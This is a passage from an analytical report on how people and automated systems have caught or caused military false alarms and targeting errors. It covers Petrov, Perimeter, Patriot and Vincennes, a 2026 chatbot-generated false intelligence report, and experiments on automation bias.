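The most famous story from this period is about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. His military assistant, William Odom, woke him at 3 a.m. to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to phone the president, Odom called to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed the incident in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, 1980. The hour and the numbers fit June better. If the story is accurate, the alarm nearly reached the president even though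 the officers on duty already doubted it.

Official bodies disagreed about how serious these alarms were. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war. They were thinking of the many decisions that still had to be made between starting a bomber's engines and launching an attack. GAO thought the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". A rival can also see an alert and respond to it. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter about the November alarm. In 1980, reporters asked a US defense official whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. The official could not promise that they would not.

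Senators Hart and Goldwater also worried about missing a real attack. Officers had spotted the bad data, but an air of confusion followed, and the senators asked whether the officers could have recognized a real attack that began during it. Brown likewise feared that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. A crew that learns to distrust its screens will stop more false alarms but will also be more likely to miss an attack.

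### Why Petrov doubted the computer

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet warning bunker south of Moscow when the computer reported that the United States had launched missiles, eventually counting five. Relations were very tense because NATO was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*), and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard earlier that month. The satellite appeared to be working properly, but Petrov told his commanders that the alarm was false, although he could not yet know this. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had triggered it.

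He later gave several reasons. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, so five made little sense. He did not fully trust the new satellites. The ground radars showed nothing, though Physics Today notes that they would have picked up real missiles only minutes later, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first. He also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut".

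Petrov had better grounds for distrusting the warning system than most duty officers would have had, and an officer who knew it only from its manual might have believed its warning. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning the system's software. He also regularly worked 12-hour shifts in the bunker. The military had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

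A Union of Concerned Scientists fact sheet says in one place that an officer following the rules in Petrov's position would have recommended a launch, and in another that he would have reported an incoming attack. RFE/RL writes that Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, which fits the second, milder account. Soviet commanders and political leaders would still have had to decide how to respond.

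The warning system may also have had a programmed threshold for alerting senior command. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), a blog post that seems to reproduce a press account, reports that a single launch would not normally have been passed up the chain of command, but that five missiles triggered an automatic alert to the general staff. If so, Petrov's message contradicted an automatic warning that his superiors already had.

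A program that waited for radar confirmation would not have reacted to the false alarm that night, and neither would one that ignored any attack of fewer than 100 missiles. But the second program would also have ignored a small real attack, and it would have reacted to the false alarm of November 1979, when the screens showed 1,400 missiles by the National Security Archive's count. Petrov's argument that the attack was too small to be real would have failed then too. The American officers were right in 1979 because they checked the sensors.

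Like Petrov, American officers departed from procedure on October 3, 1979, when one of three radars on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up a falling rocket body. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have called a conference that included Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers considered it but did not do so at once. Odom, who was on the call, found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to be left.

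Some specialists doubt that Petrov prevented a war. Soviet planners had built their forces mainly to absorb a strike and retaliate with whatever survived, not to launch as soon as sensors reported an attack, as the popular version assumes. Commanders therefore had a reason to wait for radar or explosions to confirm an attack. Petrov himself does not seem to have claimed that he saved the world. The episode is strong evidence that someone who understands a machine's weaknesses can catch its mistake, but much weaker evidence that he alone prevented a launch.

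### Accurate sensors and mistaken people

On January 25, 1995, a Russian radar correctly detected a rocket off the coast of Norway. It was a scientific rocket launched to study the northern lights, but its flight resembled that of a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the people who needed it. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that Russian nuclear forces went on full alert and that President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. Russian satellites monitoring the American missile fields detected no further launches, and the leadership called off the alarm. Better radar software might not have helped, because the missing information was Norway's notice.

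Human error caused the false alarm in Hawaii on January 13, 2018. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill at a change of shift, using a recorded script that included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". One employee, who later told investigators that the attack had seemed real, selected the live alert and clicked through the software's confirmation prompt. Phones across the state warned of an incoming ballistic missile. The military confirmed within minutes that nobody had launched one, but the agency had no cancellation message ready and did not send a correction to the same phones until 38 minutes after the alert.

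The Hawaii alert was a civil defense warning, and nobody in the nuclear chain of command acted on it. It is still useful here because the sensors were right and a person unknowingly overrode them. Software that blocked live alerts without a matching military warning would have prevented it, as would requiring a second person to approve it. The agency adopted a two-person rule afterwards.

The Soviet submarine B-59 is the best-known case of human restraint, and one of the most disputed. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard the submarine, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and out of contact with Moscow, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo.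 In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm Savitsky, and the submarine surfaced.

Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. In his own 1997 account, Arkhipov said the greatest danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, firing and dazzling the officers with searchlights. Even if Orlov was right, the episode is evidence both for and against relying on people, since one officer's misreading created the danger that another officer removed.

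### Which checks worked

| Episode | What failed first | What contradicted the alarm | Who or what stopped it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Procedure: testing on a live system | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Warning officers | 6 to 8 minutes |
| NORAD, June 3, 1980 | Hardware: a chip, made worse by message design | No sensor detections; screens disagreed | Warning officers | Doubts within minutes; alert ended after 33 |
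| NORAD, June 6, 1980 | The same chip | No sensor detections | Warning officers | 17 minutes |
| Soviet satellite, 1983 | Sensor: sunlight on clouds | Too few missiles; no radar confirmation | Petrov | Minutes |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Procedure: a notice went astray | Satellites saw no other launches | Russian officers and leaders | Minutes |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Person: an employee misunderstood a drill | No military warning | State and military officials | 38 minutes |
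| B-59, 1962 | Person: the captain misread signals | No order or news of war | Arkhipov, by one account | Unclear |

People stopped every one of these alarms, but usually with help from a second machine. In 1979, 1980 and 1995, officers compared an alarming display with a sensor that showed nothing. A computer could make that comparison, and NORAD's engineers automated part of it after June 1980. They added a display of what NORAD was sending and programs to check that each outgoing message matched the data behind it. This supports using software to help officers assess warnings, because it would probably have found the contradiction faster than they did.

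Other alarms ended because someone knew something that no sensor could provide. On October 5, 1960, a radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as dozens of Soviet missiles. Officers had reason to doubt the warning because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Petrov similarly drew on his sense of what a sensible American attack would look like. A programmer could build some of this knowledge into a machine, but only by thinking of it beforehand.

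Backup systems have also failed together. On November 24, 1961, SAC lost contact with both the Greenland radar and NORAD headquarters. Officers thought a double breakdown was so unlikely that it might mean an attack, and SAC ordered its whole alert force to prepare for takeoff. The crew of a bomber circling nearby reported that the radar was still there. A single AT&T switch in Colorado had cut all the lines, although the company had promised separate circuits. The officers' reasoning would have been sound if the lines had been independent. This common-cause failure would also have misled a program built on the same assumption, and the program could not have checked with a bomber crew unless its designers had planned for that.

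### Able Archer and human misjudgment

People can also create a crisis when every sensor is working. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in Europe in a command exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet leaders worried that it might be cover for a real attack. The Soviet Union increased its intelligence flights and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness.

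Accounts still differ on how frightened Soviet leaders were during the 1983 war scare. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a presidential advisory board found in 1990 that the United States might inadvertently have put relations "on a hair trigger". History News Network's *1983* reports that researchers at the National Security Archive consider the scare the closest the Cold War came to open war since 1962. Moving aircraft to higher readiness is far short of deciding to use them, and the evidence does not establish that Soviet leaders were about to strike.

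On any of these readings, either Soviet leaders mistook an exercise for a possible attack or American analysts underestimated a real Soviet fear. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and decided not to raise the West's own alert level. His decision may have kept the crisis from growing, but the advisory board later judged it more lucky than well informed.

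The Soviet Union was already using a computer to assess the threat of attack at the time of Able Archer, so the episode does not show that a machine would have judged better. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* describes VRYAN, a program created in 1979 that used military, political and economic indicators to estimate the risk of an American first strike. People chose the indicators and supplied the data, so if they already feared an attack, the program could turn their fear into a number that looked objective.

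Chatham House, a British research institute, treats human judgment as both a safeguard and a source of error. People with nuclear duties often come from similar backgrounds and share preconceptions. In a military hierarchy, they may also follow procedures without question or trust warning technology too much. Petrov's superiors could not have relied on every duty officer to act as he did.

### Survivors and secrets

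Near misses are good evidence of how errors arise and how people catch them, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody has a complete list. NORAD told the senators that its computers and communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980. The May 28 alarm stayed out of the public record for decades. Blair wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. Even less is known about most other nuclear states, and Chatham House notes that governments often play down the incidents they do disclose.

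The record is also limited to false alarms that were stopped in time, because few people might be left to study one that led to nuclear war. The last safeguard therefore always appears to have a perfect record, whether it was a careful officer, a slow computer or luck.

The absence of a mistaken launch makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the risk was tolerable or alarming. Suppose the chance of a mistaken launch was the same every year from 1960 to 2025. At 0.1 percent a year, the world had a 94 percent chance of getting through all 66 years without one. At 1 percent a year, the chance was 52 percent, and at 3 percent a year, it was 13 percent.

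Engineers estimate the risk of events that have never happened by breaking a system into parts and combining the parts' failure rates. In a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), Elise Rowan explains why this is difficult for nuclear weapons. Analysts may overlook a way for the system to fail, and they may multiply probabilities as if the failures were independent when they are not. Such an estimate would have missed the risk from the AT&T switch.

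The surviving stories probably also exaggerate the human contribution. Satellites pick up many heat sources that resemble a missile's exhaust, and computers compare them with the signatures of known Soviet missiles before any officer sees them. An officer who overrules a computer can become famous, but software that correctly rejects a forest fire or a flare of sunlight rarely gets written about. Without a count of those rejections, the historical record cannot show whether people or machines are more reliable.

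The timing may also have helped. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a severe political crisis. Officers more readily believed a satellite that showed no launch because they had no other reason to expect a war that day.

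## Automated military systems in service and how they have failed

People caught the Cold War false alarms before anyone launched a missile, so those episodes reveal little about what happens when nobody catches a machine's error. Automated systems that armed forces have used for years are better evidence. One of them, the Soviet Perimeter system, is designed for nuclear retaliation and has never been used in a war. The others defended ships and bases or helped analysts produce intelligence and identify targets, and some have detailed public accident records.

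### How Perimeter works

Soviet planners feared that a surprise American strike would kill the leaders in Moscow before they could order retaliation. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described their solution from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. Accounts differ in detail, but most include these steps:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, switches the system on by sending it part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
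2. Sensors measure light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the country's leaders.
4. If it cannot, and no order to stop arrives within a set time, authority to launch passes to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters and broadcast the launch order and codes as they fly over the missile fields.
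6. Missiles in silos can launch on receiving the broadcast, without any action by their own crews.

ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes the check for contact and the officers in the bunker. Horowitz and colleagues put the waiting period at about 15 minutes to an hour. The rockets would broadcast for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on the Soviet and Russian arsenals.

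The Soviet military rehearsed the launch on November 13, 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent the launch order to a command rocket at a test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile, which flew from its silo to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

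In an ordinary launch, officers at many posts have to act, and some of them could refuse. Perimeter bypasses the crews at the silos and relies on a few people in one bunker. This reduces the number of people who might be drunk, ill or disloyal, but makes the reliability of each one far more important.

Perimeter also differs from the American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. It responds to explosions rather than missiles in flight, so sunlight reflecting off clouds could not trigger it.

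### Could it launch without anyone?

The main dispute is whether the system could ever work without the officers in the fourth step. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon, records two incompatible answers. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, described a fully automatic system already in place, whose sensors would fire the command rockets without anyone pushing a button. Asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, he replied that the system was off and that the military would activate it only in a crisis.

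Nine months later, Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger. Surikov's superior and the Communist Party's secretary for military industry approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected the design, and it "was never realized". Surikov said Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had described the system as working.

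*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* supports Surikov. In the original plan, the command rockets would have launched automatically unless an order to stop arrived in time. The military dropped that plan and deployed Perimeter as a reserve communication channel whose rockets launch only if a person orders it. In Blair's version, which falls between the two, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and machines do everything else. This leaves open whether the team had any real choice. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system "partially automatic" in an article about Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it.

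All of this evidence is testimony, much of it given years after the events. Korobushin was answering a question about American nuclear strategy and had a reason to make Soviet retaliation sound inevitable, but Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design. Both records come from an interviewer's notes, not a tape. Horowitz and colleagues add that officials who denied the system's deployment may have meant only a fully automatic version. Most likely, the Soviet Union deployed the command rockets and left the decision to fire them to people.

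### Why a crew stayed in the bunker

The Soviet military rejected the automatic version because it feared that nobody would be able to stop the program once it was running.

A crew can stop a launch but may not be able to tell whether it should. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a study of accidental war, points out that the officer in the bunker would know little beyond what the sensors and the dead communication lines had already indicated. Either could mislead. About once a year, an asteroid explodes in the atmosphere with the energy of at least 20,000 tons of TNT. In October 1990, American satellites registered a smaller explosion over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took months to identify it.

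Barrett also imagines terrorists exploding a nuclear weapon in Moscow during a crisis with the United States. The sensors would correctly detect a nuclear explosion and the lines to headquarters would be dead, but the conclusion that the United States had attacked would be wrong. An officer might reason that a real American attack would have caused many explosions, much as Petrov reasoned in 1983 that a real attack would involve more than five missiles. But the officer could not find out what had happened and would have perhaps an hour to decide.

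In Barrett's analysis, a mistaken launch happens only if leaders perceive a crisis and activate the system, the sensors and communication checks both give false indications, and the officer goes ahead. But a crisis makes most of these more likely at once. Leaders would activate the system because they expected an attack, the communication lines would be overloaded or under cyberattack, and the officer would expect an attack too.

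A serious argument for Perimeter is that a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait to see whether a warning is true, while one who fears losing his missiles may launch on an uncertain warning. Horowitz and colleagues report that the system's purpose was to influence Soviet leaders, which would explain why the Soviet Union kept it secret from the Americans it was supposed to deter. This is a good argument for communications that can survive an attack, but it does not require automating the decision to launch, because command rockets fired by officers offer much the same assurance.

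### Soviet engineers and human frailty

Soviet designers were more willing to exclude people from early warning. According to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), the engineers behind the Oko warning satellites first planned a visual channel through which an operator would help evaluate the situation, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified professionals had written the decision algorithm and kept testing and improving it, whereas an operator had less training and might be swayed by emotion.

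This argument rests almost entirely on human unreliability. An operator could still report through a separate channel that an automatic warning looked wrong, and Petrov made that kind of judgment in his 1983 report. The engineers were right that he had less time than they did, but they had not foreseen the reflections that fooled their satellite, and he had learned not to trust the satellite completely.

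The Soviet command system also used a machine to restrain the leader. According to the chapter on Soviet and Russian forces, the leader could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system had generated a "missile attack" signal, normally after radar had confirmed the satellite data. To strike first, the leader and the defense minister would both have had to order staff to create the signal manually. This requirement strengthened negative control by preventing one person from starting a war on impulse. It did not protect against errors in the warning system, because a false signal would also have allowed the leader to order a launch.

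Other automation makes a human mistake worse. Horowitz and colleagues describe Russian missiles that no longer point at American targets in peacetime but reportedly return to their wartime targets if someone launches them without a flight plan. This saves time in a war, but it also means that an accidental launch could hit the United States instead of landing harmlessly.

### Perimeter today

In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Russia has modernized the system, according to an Interfax item reproduced in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading the country's nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today".

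None of these statements shows how much of Perimeter is automatic now. Ryabikhin mentions claims that artificial intelligence runs its central component, but describes them as unconfirmed. The Russian government has released almost nothing about how the system works, and outsiders cannot check whether officers still make the final decision.

### A third of a second at Dhahran

The Patriot, an American air defense system, has a much fuller public record. Its computer tracks aircraft and missiles, identifies threats and can fire interceptors, with or without a person's approval for each shot. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

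The GAO traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, just as one third is in decimals. The computer had room for only 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short and used a number that was too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

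3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud traveling at about 1,700 meters per second covers nearly 600 meters in that time. After the radar first detected the missile, the computer calculated where it should appear next and searched only that area. Because of the timing error, it searched the wrong area, found nothing and dropped the track, which in nuclear warning terms is a missed attack.

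Tracking depends on the difference between two times, so the drift would have done little harm if it had affected every part of the calculation equally. But programmers had improved the time conversion in some parts of the software and missed others, so the errors no longer canceled out.

People had several chances to prevent the failure. Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot at Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, so they did not expect a battery to run for days. Two weeks before the attack, Israel warned that its Patriots lost accuracy after eight hours. American officials assumed that their own crews did not run the system much longer than that. They later told crews that "very long run times" could cause problems, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in about a minute. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day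 after the attack.

The failure came from a design error and did not require any soldier at the battery to be careless. Every Patriot with the same software drifted at the same rate. A second battery that had been running just as long would therefore have been a poor backup, whereas two tired officers do not usually make the same mistake at the same moment.

### How Patriot crews supervised the machine in 2003

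During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile attacking the battery's radar. On April 2, Patriots shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classified that aircraft as a ballistic missile.

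In both cases, people had the final authority to fire, but they trusted the radar's false indications. Army investigators quoted by Horowitz and colleagues found a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot force. Although the system was officially there to support the crews' decisions, in practice it came close to selecting targets itself.

The shootdown of the Tornado had causes beyond operator laziness. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so it had a poor picture of nearby friendly aircraft. The crew thought a missile was coming straight at them and had very little time to check. The Defense Science Board later found that the Army had trained operators to trust the largely automatic software.

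The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the systems may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if they misclassified a friendly aircraft only once in every million observations, they would make several dangerous mistakes. A crew that sees thousands of correct classifications has little reason to suspect the next one and little practice at overruling it. Patriot crews now train on situations in which the automation is wrong.

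A newer system seems to have produced similar behavior. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members as targets in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 percent of the time. Human approval does little to prevent errors if the person only confirms what the software has chosen.

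### The *Vincennes* and the crew that misread its data

The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 is the best example in favor of giving machines more authority. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving toward the ship.

The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its sensor data, so Navy investigators could compare it with the crew's reports. The airliner was climbing through about 12,000 feet and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members reported that it was descending and that they had received a military code. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had concluded that the aircraft was not a threat.

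The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its officers had heard that Iran had moved F-14s to the airport the airliner took off from. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, and killed 37 sailors. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the information they had. Once someone had called the airliner an F-14, others interpreted the evidence to fit.

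People were the weaker part here, and screening for drugs or disloyalty would not have helped. A program that compared successive altitude readings would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. But the equipment's design also contributed to the mistake. The main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so officers had to work it out from changing numbers during a battle. The operator who reported the military code may have picked up a signal from an aircraft on the runway, because the device that read the codes was still set to that location.

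If Aegis had been making the decision, it might have fired too. An unidentified aircraft was flying toward a ship in combat and did not answer radio warnings, and the program's rules might have classified it as hostile on those facts. The accident is strong evidence for a clear alert when the system's data contradict what the crew believes, but weaker evidence for removing the crew from the decision.

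### A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship

Generative AI can misread a sensor, and it can also create a false report. On September 18, 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) dates the incident only to earlier that year.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fuller account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then had AI rewrite this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed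 personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.

CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. The military commands that reporters contacted did not immediately comment. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", though the second claim is that person's judgment about how China would have reacted. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

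Officials called off the operation after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's error. Keating writes that it is not known exactly how they discovered the mistake, which makes the safeguards hard to judge. If a required review caught the error, the safeguards worked, although very late, but if one official happened to become suspicious, the next false report might get through.

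The second use of AI may have been as harmful as the first. A familiar format made the chatbot's guess look like the work of trained analysts who had checked their sources. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always presented intelligence without explaining where it came from. AI, she said, makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. An officer receiving the report could not easily tell that its main claim came from the chatbot rather than from a spy or an intercepted message.

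### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that outdated data were the likely cause. The role of Maven, the software that the American military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets, is still in question.

The strike on the school in Minab is not clear evidence that an AI system chose a school. If the database still listed the school as a military site, a person using it could have chosen the same target without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because targeting databases did not show its correct location, and no machine had recommended that target.

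AI may still have made an outdated record more dangerous. The military struck 1,000 targets that day in an operation that Maven helped coordinate, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Keating. At that pace, analysts would have less time to find out when each site was last checked. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the software to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This should help if the system contains newer information, but rereading an old record that nobody has updated will not correct it.

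### Six kinds of machine failure

| Failure | Example | What a person might do better |
|---|---|---|
| Brittle response to unforeseen conditions | Patriot, 1991: a battery ran for longer than its designers expected | Notice that conditions have changed, if someone has explained the limits |
| Identical faults across units | F-22 fighters, 2007: eight aircraft had the same malfunction | Make different mistakes from a colleague |
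| Stale data | Minab, 2026 (probable) | Little, unless someone checks the record |
| Hidden provenance | Chinese ship, 2026 | Explain where a claim came from |
| Deception by an adversary | An infected drive in a US military laptop, 2008 | Ask why the data look odd, although people can also be fooled |
| Loss of operator skill | Air France Flight 447, 2009 | Take over, if the person has kept in practice |

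When eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line, a software error they all shared disabled their navigation, fuel subsystems and some of their communications. The pilots' skill would have made no difference. In nuclear command, this would be a common-cause failure, and adding more units with the same software would not protect against it.

The infected drive gave a foreign intelligence agency access to classified American networks, and Barrett cites it to show that keeping a system off the internet does not fully protect it. An adversary might not need to enter the network at all. Perimeter treats a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact as signs of an American attack, so a third country that caused both could cause a false alarm.

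The usual remedy for the other failures is to have a person take over, but loss of skill makes this less effective. After the autopilot disconnected, the Air France crew had manual control of a working aircraft but did not understand how it was behaving, and all 228 people aboard died. A nuclear officer who had spent years accepting correct warnings might be equally unprepared for a wrong one.

People are open to most of these failures too, and the *Vincennes* crew did worse than its machine.

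### What carries over to nuclear decisions

Patriot crews had to decide within moments and mostly on their own. In a nuclear alert, officers at several command posts would confer, and a president would normally have at least a few minutes, so they would have more chances to catch an error of the kind that destroyed the Tornado. A battery that holds its fire may lose the people it protects within seconds, but a country with missile submarines at sea can wait and still retaliate. The designers of its command system can therefore demand much stronger evidence of an attack.

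Horowitz and colleagues expect that governments will accept riskier automation if they doubt their forces could survive a first strike. They report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and that China is investing in AI decision support partly for that reason. A government with that worry might set its software to react to weaker evidence.

Testing is harder to apply to nuclear decision software, because nobody could test it against real wars. The Patriot had years of exercises, real targets and huge numbers of aircraft to observe, and it still had serious faults when it was used in war. A small program is easier to check than a large one. NASA's engineers reduced errors in the space shuttle's software to nearly zero, but it had only about 500,000 lines of code, compared with more than 20 million for the F-35 fighter. Even with perfect code,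 the officer in Barrett's bunker would not have known who had attacked Moscow.

Machines also have trouble with context. Klare gives the example of a sudden enemy troop movement, which could be preparation for an attack or a normal rotation. The error about the Chinese ship was of this type, because the source of the danger was the chatbot's conclusion about the cargo, not a faulty sensor.

Failures in conventional military systems may affect nuclear decisions directly, because the two kinds of system may not stay separate. The Pentagon has been building a network called Joint All-Domain Command and Control to collect data from all its forces and send summaries to commanders at machine speed. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that this network and nuclear command were "intertwined", although some nuclear parts would have to stay separate. Klare worries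 that data from a conventional battle would flow automatically into the computers that assess a nuclear threat. A false report about a ship could then raise the apparent risk of nuclear war even if the nuclear warning system was working correctly.

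## Experiments on people who work with automated advice

Plans for decision support usually keep a person in charge of the warning, on the assumption that the person will notice when the machine is wrong. The Patriot crews of 2003 and the false report about a Chinese ship cast doubt on that assumption. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, reports that automation bias has caused harm ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. But we can't learn from accidents how often people go along with a faulty machine, because nobody investigates the cases where they catch the fault. Experimenters can measure this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

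Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong automated advice, and an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. In a nuclear warning center, the first could lead staff to report an attack because of a computer fault, and the second could lead them to miss a real attack.

### The cockpit simulations

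Much of the early evidence comes from simulated flights in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. The researchers told them that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong.

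The eight flights took about 67 minutes and included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
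| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They could have seen that each instruction was wrong by glancing at the gauges or the map.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, because it was right about most events. Such an aid is worth having if all mistakes are equally serious, but in a warning center some are far worse than others. Software that helped officers classify routine rocket launches could still do more harm than good if it made them more likely to accept a false report of an attack.

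The students knew the aid was fallible. On average they estimated that it announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Warning people that a machine is fallible may therefore do little good. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Experienced pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Nearly all of them still shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine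 running.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, also tested pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits. They found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a reason for caution about the historical record too, because Petrov and other officers explained years later why they had doubted an alarm, and they may have reconstructed some of their reasons.

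### Why people follow a wrong instruction

The students in the flight experiment might have read the gauges and trusted the computer more, or they might never have looked at the gauges. To find out which, Skitka gave written scenarios to 200 other students. In one, a computer and the gauges disagreed about which of two aircraft engines was failing. The scenario included both readings and how often each source was correct. Students mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer.

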